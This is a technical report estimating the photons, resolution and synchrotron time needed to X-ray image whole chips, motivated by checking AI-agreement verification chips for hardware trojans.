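# How long it takes to image a whole chip with X-rays, and whether every verification chip could be checked

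## The chip, the imaging method and the question

X-ray imaging can map the wiring inside a computer chip without cutting it into slices. The X-rays come from a synchrotron, a ring in which electrons circulate at almost the speed of light and give off X-rays. At its best, the method can now separate features of 4 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), but only over very small areas. The sharpest images of real chips are at most a few hundredths of a millimetre across, while a whole chip measures several millimetres on a side.

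Chip makers and people who study how states could verify an agreement on AI both have reasons to want whole chips imaged at that sharpness. States that promise to limit or monitor their AI development would want evidence that the others comply, and several proposals would get that evidence from specially built chips. Each state would then depend on chips that a rival may have designed or made. Imaging the inside of a chip is one way to gain confidence in it, but whether states could image every such chip or only a random few depends on how long each one takes.

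### Verification chips and the reason to look inside

A verification chip reports on, or restricts, the use of AI hardware so that the parties to an agreement can check compliance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one called a guarantee processor. It would share a tamper-proof enclosure with an AI accelerator, the kind of chip that does the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models, and would have access to all data and instructions going to or from the accelerator. It could sign a statement that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also stop the accelerator once an operating licence has expired. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes a different device, a network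 tap, which would intercept the data that AI chips exchange so that inspectors can compare it with what the operator declared.

Neither side has much reason to trust such a device without checking it. If the inspected state's own suppliers made it, it might sign false statements. If a rival made it, it might contain a deliberate flaw. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that such a flaw in the licence mechanism might let one bloc restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways. A flaw made by secretly adding or altering circuitry is called a hardware trojan. Ordinary factory tests may miss a trojan, because it can stay inactive until it receives a signal that only its author knows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists designing and verifying a secure processor among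 the main difficulties of the whole approach.

So researchers keep proposing physical inspection. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest publishing the processor's design so that outsiders can analyse it and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest that inspectors test a small random sample of finished devices and image at least some of them in great detail.

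Baker and colleagues split the check into two steps, and an image can settle only the first, which is whether the manufactured layout matches the claimed one. An inspector compares the image with the design file, which specifies where every wire and connection should be and is usually in a format called GDS-II. The second step is to check whether the claimed design is itself free of backdoors. The image comparison would not reveal a backdoor in the design, because a faithfully manufactured chip would still match its design file. A state that distrusts only the factory therefore gets most of what it wants from the first step, while one that also distrusts the designer needs a separate analysis of the circuit.

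Not everyone thinks trust in a single chip is worth pursuing. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed the ways to verify a chip's design and manufacture and found that no single technique gives sufficient protection. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips where a successful attack would do most damage. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite that survey and go further. Because, they write, nobody can patch a trojan out of a chip already in service, they designed a monitoring device that needs no processor trusted by both sides. It uses passive optical splitters to let each party watch the signals independently. But the device covers only the traffic into and out of a data centre, so it can stop the results of hidden work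 from being exported but does not directly prevent the work itself. An agreement that governs what each accelerator does still needs a chip that both sides trust, and that verification chip would be among those for which Ilhan and colleagues recommend the strictest checks.

### A die in cross-section

The die is the rectangular piece of silicon inside a chip's package, the protective housing with external contacts. It carries one complete circuit. Most of its thickness is plain silicon, typically hundreds of micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre), which in most designs only supports the circuit. The transistors, the switches that do the computing, sit at the surface of this silicon, and the wiring lies above them.

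A modern processor has more than 15 layers of wiring, according to *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022), an account by two of the scientists who brought this kind of X-ray imaging to chips. The layers nearest the transistors have the thinnest and most densely packed wires. The wires get wider and sparser further up, and the top layer ends in the pads that connect the die to its package. Short vertical connections join each layer to the next. The transistors and wiring together make up the circuit layer, which is the part an inspector wants to see.

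Engineers describe how crowded a layer is by its pitch, the width of one wire plus the gap to the next. Levi and Aeppli say the closest wires in leading processors are tens of nanometres apart. As a rough guide, the tightest pitch is about 40 nm in the manufacturing processes called "7 nm" and about 30 nm in those called "5 nm". The names refer to generations of technology, and no wire in a 7 nm chip is 7 nm wide.

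Pitch determines the resolution an inspector needs, meaning the smallest feature size an image can separate. To tell two neighbouring wires apart, an image has to separate each wire from the gap between them, and a wire and a gap each take up about half the pitch. A resolution of 20 nm is therefore just enough for every wiring layer of a chip whose smallest pitch is 40 nm. If the smallest pitch is 30 nm, the lowest wires begin to run together at this resolution, but the coarser layers above them stay clear. The team around Levi and Aeppli used a resolution of 500 nm for overview scans, which shows only broad structures.

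The same team tried a finer setting, 19 nm, on a chip of the 16 nm generation. As an early test, they put a small flaw into the design file for the wiring layer closest to the silicon and compared the file with the X-ray image. The mismatch was obvious at once. This is encouraging for checking the lowest wires of a 16 nm chip, but the flaw was in the file rather than the chip, and the people looking for it had put it there.

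Imaging transistors takes a finer resolution than imaging wiring. Until recently, the best X-ray resolution was about 15 nm, which was too coarse to capture the transistors of modern chips, as Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* explains. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) describes how the researchers reached 4 nm. The wiring may soon need a resolution closer to that too, because chip makers are exploring cobalt and ruthenium as replacements for copper in the finest wires, and Levi and Aeppli expect that distinguishing these will take a resolution below 10 nm. The rest of this report uses 20 nm as the resolution for checking the wiring and 4 nm for seeing the transistors as well.

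### How ptychography works

The established way to see all this destroys the chip. A laboratory grinds away one layer at a time and scans each newly exposed surface with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could speed this up by dividing the work among many copies of a chip, each ground down to a different layer, though this would require more equipment and destroy more chips. X-rays leave the circuit layer intact. This is particularly attractive for an agreement between rivals, because a second party can repeat the measurement on the same die.

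An ordinary microscope forms its image with a lens, but X-ray lenses are hard to make well enough to resolve a few nanometres. Ptychography uses no lens between the sample and the detector, and a computer forms the image instead. Its resolution therefore does not depend on the quality of the optics or the width of the beam, as *First X-ray spectral ptychography and resonant ptychographic computed tomography experiments* notes in its introduction.

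1. The experimenters start with a coherent beam, one whose waves keep in step across its width. Levi and Aeppli compare it with a laser pointer, as against an incandescent bulb that shines in every direction. A synchrotron delivers X-rays of both kinds, and only the coherent share is of use here.

2. They direct the beam at a small spot on the sample. In the team's first experiments on a processor the spot was 2 µm wide, roughly a hundred times the size of the features that the final image would show.

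3. The metal wires and the insulation between them scatter the X-rays. The scattered waves overlap, strengthen each other in some directions and cancel in others, and a detector several metres away records the resulting pattern of light and dark, the diffraction pattern. Fine features send X-rays further from the centre of the pattern than coarse ones do.

4. A motorised stage shifts the sample by less than the width of the spot, and the detector records another pattern. This goes on until overlapping spots cover the whole area of interest.

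5. A computer works backwards from the patterns to the sample. It needs the overlap for this. A detector counts photons, the individual packets of X-ray light, and so registers how strong the wave is at each point but not its phase, the stage of its cycle at which it arrives. From a single pattern without phases many different samples would be possible. Overlap removes most of this freedom, because each patch of the sample contributes to several patterns and has to fit all of them. The program begins with a guess, calculates the patterns the guess would produce, corrects the guess where they disagree with the measured ones, and repeats.

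By the relation in the third step, a row of wires with pitch *d* deflects X-rays of wavelength *λ* by an angle of about *λ*/*d*. The first experiments used a wavelength of 0.21 nm, and their target resolution was 13 nm, which corresponds to a pitch of 26 nm. This gives an angle of about 0.008 radians, or less than half a degree. At the detector, 7 metres away, the deflected X-rays land about 57 mm from the centre of the pattern. If no photons reach the detector that far out, the image will not show wires that fine, however good the computation.

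The fifth step produces a projection, a flat image of the sample from one angle, in which all the layers overlap like bones in a medical X-ray. To distinguish the layers, the experimenters turn the sample a little, make another projection, and repeat this until they have enough angles for a computer to work out the structure in three dimensions.

### Why a flat die has to lie at a slant

For their first images, Levi, Aeppli and their colleagues bought an Intel Pentium processor in a shop, removed the package and cut out a cylinder 10 µm wide. X-rays cannot cross a whole die from every side, but they can cross a cylinder that thin from any side, so the team could stand it upright in the beam and turn it about its own axis. This is the usual form of tomography, the principle behind a hospital CT scanner.

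This does not work for a die 10 mm wide. When the die turns edge-on to the beam, the X-rays have to pass through 10 mm of material, and the penetration depth was only around 30 µm. Laminography avoids this by tilting the die to the beam and turning it about the axis perpendicular to its own surface, like a record on a sloping turntable. The beam then always crosses the die at the same slant and never runs along its length. The stage also moves the die sideways so that every part of it passes through the beam.

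In the LamNI instrument at the Swiss Light Source, the synchrotron of the Paul Scherrer Institute, the angle between the beam and the axis of rotation is 61 degrees. Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues (2020) describe the instrument in *LamNI*. The synchrotron's ring has since been upgraded to a newer and brighter type (Holler, 2026). *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography* (2023) gives the settings for one measurement of a small piece of a 16 nm chip. The stage turned the chip in steps of 0.18 degrees, which makes 2,000 projections for a full circle, and at each angle the detector recorded diffraction patterns at 200 positions, for a total of 400,000 patterns. Computing each projection took 1,000 rounds of guess and correction.

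The tilt lengthens the path through a layer of thickness *t* to *t* / cos 61°, a little over twice *t*. The path through a 10 µm circuit layer is therefore about 21 µm, which is within the penetration depth, and roughly half the photons get through. Only about one photon in a billion would get through the 300 µm of plain silicon underneath at the same angle and photon energy. Someone therefore has to grind most of this silicon away before the measurement, or the beamline (the experimental station with its own optics, stage and detector) has to use higher-energy X-rays, which penetrate further. The term "non-destructive" is fairly accurate for the circuit, but less so for the package and the back of the die.

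Laminography also reduces image quality. Because no projection shows the die from the side, the data lack some information about how the structure changes with depth. Specialists call this gap the missing cone, after its shape in the mathematical space where they combine the projections. At a tilt of 61 degrees, the cone extends 29 degrees to either side of the axis. The images show the wires within a layer clearly, but the upper and lower boundaries of the layers stay ambiguous even after a full set of 2,000 projections. Increasing the tilt to 80 degrees would narrow the cone to 10 degrees on either side of the axis, but the path through the circuit layer would grow to 58 µm, and far fewer photons would reach the detector.

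### The reference die

Chips vary in size and experiments have imaged different things, so this report uses a reference die for comparisons. It measures 10 mm by 10 mm and has a circuit layer 10 µm thick. The Swiss instrument can scan an area of up to 12 mm by 12 mm, so the whole die would fit.

A convenient unit for the amount of imaging is the resolution element, a cube whose side equals the resolution. At 20 nm the reference die is 500,000 elements long, 500,000 wide and 500 deep, which gives 1.25 × 10^14 elements. At 4 nm each side divides into five times as many, and the total rises by a factor of 5³ = 125, to about 1.6 × 10^16. Going from the wiring to the transistors thus multiplies the contents of the die by 125 before any other difficulty enters. (Computed images use still smaller cells, called voxels, normally half the resolution on each side, so that eight of them fill one element.)

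For a die of another size with an equally thick circuit layer, the count changes in proportion to the area.

| Die | Area | Elements at 20 nm | Elements at 4 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small verification chip | 25 mm² | 3.1 × 10^13 | 3.9 × 10^15 |
| Reference die | 100 mm² | 1.25 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Large AI accelerator | 800 mm² | 1.0 × 10^15 | 1.25 × 10^17 |

The small chip is a plausible size for a standalone guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne want theirs to be able to double-check one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator, which takes about 1/192 of that accelerator's computing power. This would need a few square millimetres of silicon if area scaled exactly with computing power. An area of 25 mm² leaves a sensible margin for inexact scaling and for the memory, cryptographic circuits and external connections the processor also needs.

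The large die matters because the verification circuitry might be part of the accelerator itself. Petrie and Aarne favour this option for security, since signals that never leave a chip are harder to tamper with. An inspector would then have to image at least the verification block and its connections to the rest of the die, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the block could be a decoy that isn't properly connected. A die of 800 mm² would also need a stage with a longer reach than the Swiss one.

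Scaling by area works for quantities that grow with the amount of material imaged, such as photons, patterns and data, but not for work that each die needs regardless of size, such as removing the package and aligning the sample.

The calculation starts with the number of photons needed to image the reference die at each resolution. Dividing that number by the coherent flux, the rate at which a synchrotron can supply usable photons, gives the shortest possible time. Further limits come from how fast detectors can record diffraction patterns and stages can move the die, and from the need to store the data and turn it into an image. Comparing these limits with the rates measured on real chips gives a realistic time for one die, which is then used to calculate how many verification chips the world's synchrotrons could check.

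## How many photons a full die needs

Photons reach a detector at random. If a patch of the sample sends 10,000 photons to the detector on average, repeated measurements vary by about 100, the square root of 10,000. A very thin piece of copper changes the total by a percent or two, and it becomes visible only when that change clearly exceeds the random variation. More photons help because the change grows in proportion to their number, while the variation grows only with the square root. Du and Jacobsen (2020), in *Relative merits and limiting factors for x-ray and electron microscopy*, used this to derive a general formula for the exposure an image needs, with cells and tissue in mind. Du, Di and colleagues (2021) applied it to whole chips in *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens*.

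### The formula for one pixel

Copper stands out from silicon mainly because it shifts the phase of X-rays more. The size of the shift depends on the photon energy, measured in kiloelectronvolts (keV). Deng, Hong and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Nanoscale x-ray imaging of circuit features without wafer etching* that at 10 keV, a wavelength of 0.124 nm, 50 nm of copper shifts the phase by 0.029 radians more than 50 nm of silicon does. For 20 nm of copper, the difference is 0.0116 radians, or two thirds of a degree.

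Du and colleagues model a microscope that turns such phase shifts into differences in brightness, and they consider it a good approximation to ptychography as well. A small shift *φ* changes the brightness of a pixel by a fraction 2*φ*, so if *n* photons cross the pixel, the copper changes the count by 2*φn*. The count with copper and the count without it each vary by √*n*, and their difference varies by √(2*n*). Dividing the change by the variation gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which comes to *φ*√(2*n*). To reach a given SNR, the pixel therefore needs

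*n* = SNR² / (2*φ*²)

photons. The phase shift is *φ* = 2π*a*Δ*δ* / *λ*. Substituting this and allowing for absorption leads to the formula that Du and colleagues use:

*n* = (SNR² / 8π²) × (*λ*² / *a*²) × (1 / Δ*δ*²) × e^(*μT*)

- **SNR** is 5. This is the Rose criterion, which comes from studies of how well people detect features in noisy pictures. The photon count grows with its square.
- ***λ*** is the wavelength and **Δ*δ*** the contrast, meaning the difference between copper and silicon in how strongly they refract X-rays. The *λ*² in the formula is misleading on its own, because Δ*δ* also grows with *λ*². The net effect is that doubling the photon energy quadruples the number of photons, before absorption.
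- ***a*** is the thickness of the feature. Du and colleagues set it equal to the resolution, so the smallest detail is a cube, 20 nm deep as well as 20 nm wide.
- **e^(*μT*)** makes up for photons that the rest of the sample absorbs. *T* is the thickness of material above and below the feature, and *μ* measures how strongly that material absorbs.

For 20 nm of copper at 10 keV, the formula gives about 93,000 photons per pixel without absorption. Deng and colleagues calculated the case of a chip with 240 µm of silicon and 2 µm of copper in the beam's way, where only about one photon in nine gets through. That raises the requirement to 8.4 × 10^5. (Their printed formula has an extra factor of 2 in the exponent, but their own figure comes out only without it.)

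### How well experiments support it

Deng and colleagues also took images of two chips at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago. The first was a 65 nm generation chip with eight copper wiring layers, which they imaged from one direction through its full 300 µm of silicon and again after polishing it down to 240 µm. The second was a commercial memory chip. They had ground a shallow dimple into it to expose its layers, so they could compare the X-ray images with electron microscope pictures. The beam delivered 2,600 photons per square nanometre, or about 1.0 × 10^6 on a square 20 nm wide, which is roughly a quarter more than predicted.

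Du and colleagues present this experiment as a close match, with the predicted 8.4 × 10^5 photons producing a resolution of 18 nm. But in the original paper, 18 nm is the resolution the team expected from the exposure. They calculated it by scaling the prediction itself, so it can't confirm the prediction. They measured the sharpness of wire edges in the memory chip, where the brightness changed over 11.6 nm. From this and the diffraction patterns, they concluded only that the resolution was better than 20 nm. They didn't have enough beam time to image the same area twice, which would have allowed a stricter test.

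A resolution better than 20 nm still suggests that the formula does not underestimate the number of photons needed, and it may even overestimate it. But the memory chip's silicon was at most 130 µm thick, so more photons got through it than the prediction assumes. Du and colleagues cite a second comparison, with frozen algae at 5 keV. The formula predicted that a resolution of 20 nm would take 4.5 × 10^6 photons per pixel, and the experiment reached 18 nm with 3.7 × 10^6. Together, the two cases suggest that the formula is accurate to within about a factor of two for flat images at around 20 nm.

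### Why a 3D image takes no more photons than a flat one

The Swiss measurement of a 16 nm chip used 2,000 projections to separate the wiring layers, but the total exposure needed is about the same as for a single image. Hegerl and Hoppe proved in 1976, for electron microscopy, that a 3D image needs the same total exposure as a single 2D image with the same resolution and statistical quality. Microscopists call this dose fractionation because the experimenter divides one dose among all the projections.

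It works because the beam passes through every voxel at every angle, and the computer adds up the evidence about each voxel from all the projections. With 2,000 angles, each pixel of each projection needs only 420 of the 8.4 × 10^5 photons. A 20 nm piece of copper has an SNR of about 0.1 in one projection, far too low to see it. *Dose fractionation theorem in 3-D reconstruction (tomography)*, an abstract from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, explains that projections that are individually insignificant can add up to a significant 3D image.

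This works only if the computer can align the projections. If it misplaces the noisy projections by more than a fraction of the resolution, adding them up blurs away the fine details. Alignment can rely on larger features, however. A copper cube twice as wide shifts the phase twice as much and intercepts four times as many photons, which makes its SNR four times as high. By this scaling, a cube about 130 nm wide reaches an SNR of 5 in just one of the 2,000 projections, and the upper wiring of a chip has plenty of features at least that large. Programs can then refine the alignment by calculating projections from a provisional 3D image, shifting the measured projections to match, and repeating.

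Du and Jacobsen note that the principle was controversial at first. Electron microscopists now depend on it when they combine thousands of very noisy pictures of identical molecules into one 3D structure. Hegerl and Hoppe did not have incomplete sets of angles in mind, so the missing cone raises a further doubt for a die at a slant. Howells, Beetz and colleagues report in *An assessment of the resolution limitation due to radiation-damage* that McEwen, Downing and Glaeser tested this with computer simulations. The principle held with a missing range of angles, and also with strong absorption and varying contrast. The photon count should therefore apply to laminography too, although the missing cone itself remains.

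### The fourth-power law

Resolving features half as large takes 16 times as many photons. Each feature is half as thick and shifts the phase half as much, so each pixel needs four times as many photons. The pixels are also half as wide, so four times as many fit on the die. In general, photons per pixel and pixels per area both grow as the inverse square of the resolution, so the total grows as the inverse fourth power.

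Improving the resolution from 20 nm to 4 nm multiplies the number of photons needed by 5⁴ = 625, while the number of resolution elements in the die rises 125-fold. The photon count rises faster because smaller elements are harder to detect. It would rise faster still if each photon helped to image only one element, but each passes through a whole column of elements and helps to image all of them.

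Howells and colleagues derived the same law from the scattering of X-rays by a single small cube, and tested it by recording diffraction patterns of freeze-dried yeast at increasing exposures. They measured how far from the centre of each pattern the signal stayed above the detector's noise, which gives the resolution. The yeast data followed the fourth power well, as did most of their other data, but some sets gave exponents as low as 3.1. If chips had that exponent, imaging at 4 nm would take about 150 times as many photons as at 20 nm, instead of 625 times. But the evidence for the lower exponent comes from biological samples and much softer X-rays, so 625 is the safer factor for planning.

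Chips may do better than the law predicts for a different reason. The memory chip that Deng and colleagues imaged repeats the same small cell, which concentrates the scattered X-rays into bright spots. With an exposure meant for 18 nm, they saw signal at angles that correspond to features of 5 nm. This effect helps confirm a regular pattern, but it doesn't help an inspector find a single altered cell.

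The factor of 625 applies to copper in silicon, but the point of going to 4 nm is to see transistors. Their metal parts are easy enough to make out, but silicon and silicon dioxide have almost the same electron density, which determines the phase shift. The number of photons needed varies as the inverse square of the contrast, so a boundary between these two materials would take well over a thousand times as many photons as one between copper and silicon. The 4 nm totals below therefore cover the metal in and around the transistors, but not every part of them.

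### The total for the reference die

At 20 nm resolution, with pixels half that wide, the reference die measures 10^6 pixels on each side, or 10^12 pixels in all. At 8.4 × 10^5 photons per pixel, it needs about 8 × 10^17 photons. The circuit's depth adds to this total only through absorption, because each photon crosses all the layers. At 4 nm resolution, the total is about 5 × 10^20.

At 10 keV, the 8 × 10^17 photons in the smaller estimate carry about 1,300 joules, enough to warm a mug of water by one degree. They are hard to supply only because they must all be coherent.

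The formula gives the photons needed for one 20 nm feature, but multiplying by the number of 10 nm pixels assigns that many to each quarter of the feature's area, which may make the total four times too high. Du and colleagues calculate totals this way, yet elsewhere in the same paper they describe the figure as the exposure for a full 20 nm square. On that reading, the reference die needs 2.1 × 10^17 photons. Scaling the exposure that Deng and colleagues actually used to the area of the die gives 2.6 × 10^17, which supports the lower total. The higher total is best treated as a cautious estimate that leaves room for some of the losses discussed below.

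At the same number of photons per unit area, the small 25 mm² verification chip needs about 2 × 10^17 photons, and the large 800 mm² accelerator needs nearly 7 × 10^18.

### What the tilt and the photon energy change

The figure of 8 × 10^17 photons is for a beam that goes straight through 240 µm of silicon. At the Swiss tilt of 61 degrees, the path is longer, and the share of 10 keV photons that get through falls from one in nine to about one in 90. The tilted die also presents only 48% of its area to the beam, so covering it takes correspondingly fewer photons. Together, these effects raise the total about fivefold.

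A higher photon energy reverses this. Going from 10 to 15 keV weakens the phase contrast, which by itself raises the number of photons needed by a factor of 2.25, but absorption falls with roughly the cube of the energy, and about a quarter of the photons get through even at the slant. Du and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the best energy is close to the one at which 37% (1/e) of the photons pass through the sample. For chips, Deng and colleagues recommend 6 to 15 keV in general and 10 to 15 keV when the silicon is 200 µm thick or more. However, synchrotrons deliver less coherent flux at higher energies.

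The other solution is to grind away the plain silicon. If 40% of the 10 keV photons then get through the slanted circuit layer, the die needs only about 1 × 10^17 photons.

| Die and beam | Share of photons that get through | Total at 20 nm | Total at 4 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 µm of silicon, no tilt, 10 keV | 11% | 8 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^20 |
| 240 µm of silicon, tilted 61°, 10 keV | 1% | 4 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^21 |
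| 240 µm of silicon, tilted 61°, 15 keV | 26% | 4 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Circuit layer only, tilted 61°, 10 keV | 40% (assumed) | 1 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^19 |

The first row overstates the need in both of the arrangements that a laboratory would sensibly choose, by a factor of two for a thick die at 15 keV and of about seven for a thinned one. An inspection that has to leave the silicon in place, perhaps because the chip is to go back into service, can therefore still manage with a similar number of photons. (Whether the chip survives the radiation is another matter.)

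### Depth of focus

So far we have treated each projection as a simple sum of everything along the beam's path. This is accurate only within the depth of focus, the thickness of sample over which a single view stays sharp. In a thicker sample, waves scattered by the upper layers spread and interfere noticeably before they reach the lower ones. Lensless imaging has the same limit, because the effect takes place inside the sample. Du and colleagues give the depth of focus as 5.37 times the square of the resolution, divided by the wavelength.

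At 10 keV and a resolution of 20 nm, the depth of focus is 17 µm. The slanted path through the reference die's circuit layer is about 21 µm, which is slightly too long, but it fits at 15 keV, where the depth of focus is 26 µm. At 10 keV and a resolution of 4 nm, the depth of focus is only 0.7 µm, and the path is about 30 times as long.

The plain silicon matters less because it contains nothing to blur, but its back surface can degrade the image. When Deng and colleagues imaged their chip through the full 300 µm, scratches on the back left broad stripes, along with out-of-focus fringes about 200 nm apart. Polishing removed the stripes and made the fine circuitry easier to see.

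A computer can reconstruct a sample thicker than the depth of focus by dividing it into slices and calculating how the wave changes from one slice to the next. It runs the cycle of guess and correction on the whole 3D structure instead of on one projection at a time. This need not take more photons in total. Each view also gains some information about depth, so fewer angles are enough, and each angle gets a larger share of the same photons.

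An early experiment by Marchesini, Chapman and colleagues, reported in *Progress in Three-Dimensional Coherent X-Ray Diffraction Imaging*, shows that 3D imaging beyond the depth of focus is possible. They imaged gold balls 50 nm wide on a hollow pyramid 1.8 µm high, with a depth of focus of 120 nm, one fifteenth of the height. From views at one-degree intervals they computed a 3D image with a resolution close to 10 nm. But their sample was a tiny isolated object, and most of it was empty space. A die imaged at 4 nm would span twice as many depths of focus, with dense wiring in all of them and no edge within the beam. The simple photon count is well supported for 20 nm, but for 4 nm it also depends on the assumption that the slice-by-slice calculation makes full use of every photon.

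### Lost photons, uneven exposure and false alarms

Du and colleagues assume a perfectly efficient imaging system, in which every photon that could contribute to the image does. Real detectors miss some photons and have gaps between their modules, as the detector of Deng and colleagues did. Such losses raise the number of photons needed in proportion, so a system that used half of the photons leaving the die would need twice the total. Du and colleagues point out that software can correct for much of the effect of unsteady beams and small errors in the stage position. They add that noise-removal programs might reduce the number of photons needed.

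They also assume that every part of the die receives the same exposure. A focused beam is brighter in the middle than at its edge. Overlapping the spots reduces the difference, but some areas will still get more exposure than they need so that the dimmest get enough. The coarse upper wiring can't be given less exposure than the fine wiring below it, because the same photons pass through both. Photons can be saved only by exposing some areas of the die less than others.

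The SNR of 5 is more doubtful than either of these, because it applies to a person looking at a picture, and no person will look at all 1.25 × 10^14 elements of the reference die. Random noise exceeds five times its typical size, in a given direction, about once in 3.5 million cases. In an image of the whole die at 20 nm, it would look like a 20 nm piece of copper about 36 million times. Most of these false alarms would be harmless, since a real wire is many elements long and a program can average along it. But a secretly added connection might be only a few elements in size, and finding it would require a stricter threshold. An SNR of 8 would bring the expected number of false alarms from photon noise below one for the whole die. Because the photon count grows with the square of the SNR, this would take about 2.6 times as many photons, or 2 × 10^18.

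## Coherent flux and what fourth-generation synchrotrons change

Levi, Aeppli and their colleagues took their chip images at cSAXS, a Swiss beamline. Before the ring's upgrade, about 10^12 photons per second could reach the sample there, enough to deliver the 8 × 10^17 photons for the reference die in nine days. But only about one photon in 200 was coherent, or 5 × 10^9 per second, so collecting 8 × 10^17 coherent photons would take five years. Both rates come from a 2008 presentation by Bunk, who calculated them for a photon energy of 12.4 keV.

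### Why only part of a beam is coherent

X-rays leave their source over a certain width and spread by a certain angle, and the beam is more coherent when the product of the two is smaller. Diffraction makes a wave from an opening of width *w* spread by an angle of about *λ*/*w*, so this product cannot fall much below the wavelength *λ*. Photons that fit within this minimum, both horizontally and vertically, can interfere and are useful for ptychography. The others mostly blur the diffraction pattern.

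Brightness measures how tightly a source packs its photons. It is the number of photons per second for each square millimetre of source and each square milliradian of spread, counting only photons within 0.1% of the chosen energy. Multiplying it by the minimum product in each direction gives the coherent flux:

coherent flux = brightness × *λ*²

At 10 keV, a brightness of 10^21 in these units gives about 1.5 × 10^13 coherent photons per second.

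The old Swiss source was far from the minimum only in the horizontal direction, so nearly all the room for improvement was there. By Bunk's figures, the source was about 200 µm wide and 20 µm high, and its light spread by 135 microradians horizontally and 25 microradians vertically. Multiplying size by spread gives 27 nm horizontally, or 270 times the wavelength of 0.1 nm, but only five times the wavelength vertically. By this estimate, one photon in 1,350 (270 times five) would be coherent, instead of one in 200. Such estimates depend on where one draws the edges of the beam and how much of it the optics accept.

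Because of the *λ*² in the formula, coherent flux falls as photon energy rises. At the same brightness, 15 keV gives only 44% of the coherent flux that 10 keV does. *Soft X-ray Reflection Ptychography* (2026) reports about 10^11 coherent photons per second at 1 keV at the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, a ring of the older type. A source of equal brightness at 10 keV would supply only about 10^9. But 1 keV photons are no use for imaging a die, because a few micrometres of silicon stop most of them.

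An intact die imaged at a slant at 15 keV needs about four times as many photons as a thinned die at 10 keV, and at equal brightness the source supplies them 2.25 times more slowly. Grinding away the plain silicon therefore makes the exposure about nine times shorter.

### Narrower electron beams

The width and angular spread of the X-ray beam depend largely on those of the electron beam that emits it. The product of the electron beam's width and angular spread is its emittance. In a storage ring, magnets bend the electrons' path into a closed loop, and each electron loses energy in random amounts as it emits X-rays. Magnets bend lower-energy electrons more sharply, so these random losses widen the beam. Fourth-generation synchrotrons reduce this widening by replacing a few strong bends with many gentle ones, an arrangement called a multi-bend achromat.

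The Swiss ring now has groups of seven bends instead of groups of three. According to *The concept for hard X-ray beamline optics at SLS 2.0* (2024), this lowers the horizontal emittance by a factor of about 37. The High Energy Photon Source (HEPS) in China, a new ring 1,360 m around, has an emittance as low as 60 picometres. Emittance is usually calculated from the standard deviations of a beam's width and angular spread, and by that measure the diffraction limit at 10 keV is about 10 picometres. So even at HEPS, much of the light at that energy is incoherent. Later generations of rings could improve on this by several times, but not by another factor of a hundred.

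X-ray free-electron lasers are even brighter on average, but they would be a poor choice for imaging a chip, because the die has to survive many thousands of exposures. Their pulses last tens of femtoseconds, too short for heat to escape, and Du and colleagues point out that a single pulse can blast material off the sample.

### From the source to the chip

The number of coherent photons that reach the die depends heavily on how much of the spectrum the beamline lets through. The X-rays come from an undulator, a long row of magnets that makes the electrons wiggle, and their photon energies span a band about 1% wide. A monochromator then selects a narrower band, which is only about 0.01% wide at most beamlines because they use a crystal. The usual brightness figures assume a 0.1% band, so a beamline with a crystal starts with about a tenth of the coherent flux that the formula gives.

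Multilayer mirrors, which consist of a hundred or more alternating thin films, can pass a bandwidth of about 1%, ten times the conventional figure and a hundred times what a crystal passes. They lose some photons too. The Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) measured reflectivities of 74% to 82% for three coatings at 8 keV, and a monochromator needs two reflections, so roughly 55% to 67% of the photons in that band get through.

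A bandwidth of 1% looks usable for imaging the wiring at 20 nm, but part of the gain from the wider band is doubtful for the transistors. Each wavelength produces a diffraction pattern of a slightly different size, so a spread of wavelengths blurs the combined pattern. In the team's first experiments, the X-rays from the finest features landed 57 mm from the centre of the detector, where a 1% spread would have smeared them over 0.57 mm. The details in a pattern from a spot 2 µm wide are about 0.74 mm across on the detector, so they would have narrowly survived. At a resolution of 4 nm, the finest features send X-rays about 180 mm from the centre, and the smear grows to 1.8 mm, which is enough to blur out the details. The experimenters would then need a smaller spot, a narrower band or a program that models several wavelengths at once. Du and colleagues cite work on such programs, and Menzel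 (2018), in *cSAXS @ SLS-2*, says the method works particularly well for samples that respond much the same across the band.

The next losses come from the optics that concentrate the beam on a small spot. The Swiss team used a Fresnel zone plate, a disc of fine gold rings that focuses X-rays by diffraction. Pairs of curved mirrors, known as Kirkpatrick–Baez mirrors, lose less of the beam. A beamline may use one pair to form a small secondary source and a second pair to focus on the sample. Du and colleagues allow for as little as 10% of the beam getting through all four mirrors, or about 56% per mirror.

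A multilayer monochromator raises the conventional figure for coherent flux tenfold and four lossy mirrors cut it tenfold, so a beamline with both delivers about the conventional figure. With a crystal monochromator and the same mirrors, it delivers only 1% of that. Two beamlines on the same ring can therefore differ a hundredfold in coherent flux, which is about as much as the ring upgrade was meant to increase it.

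### The forecast of a 10,000-fold gain

Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues found that the available flux limited the speed, area and resolution of their chip images. In *Chip Scan*, they expected the coherent flux to rise 10,000-fold: a factor of 100 from the new type of ring, 10 from the wider bandwidth of multilayer mirrors, and 10 from replacing zone plates with Kirkpatrick–Baez mirrors or something similar. By the fourth-power law, this is just enough to improve the resolution tenfold in the same measurement time, and they predicted 2 nm instead of 19 nm.

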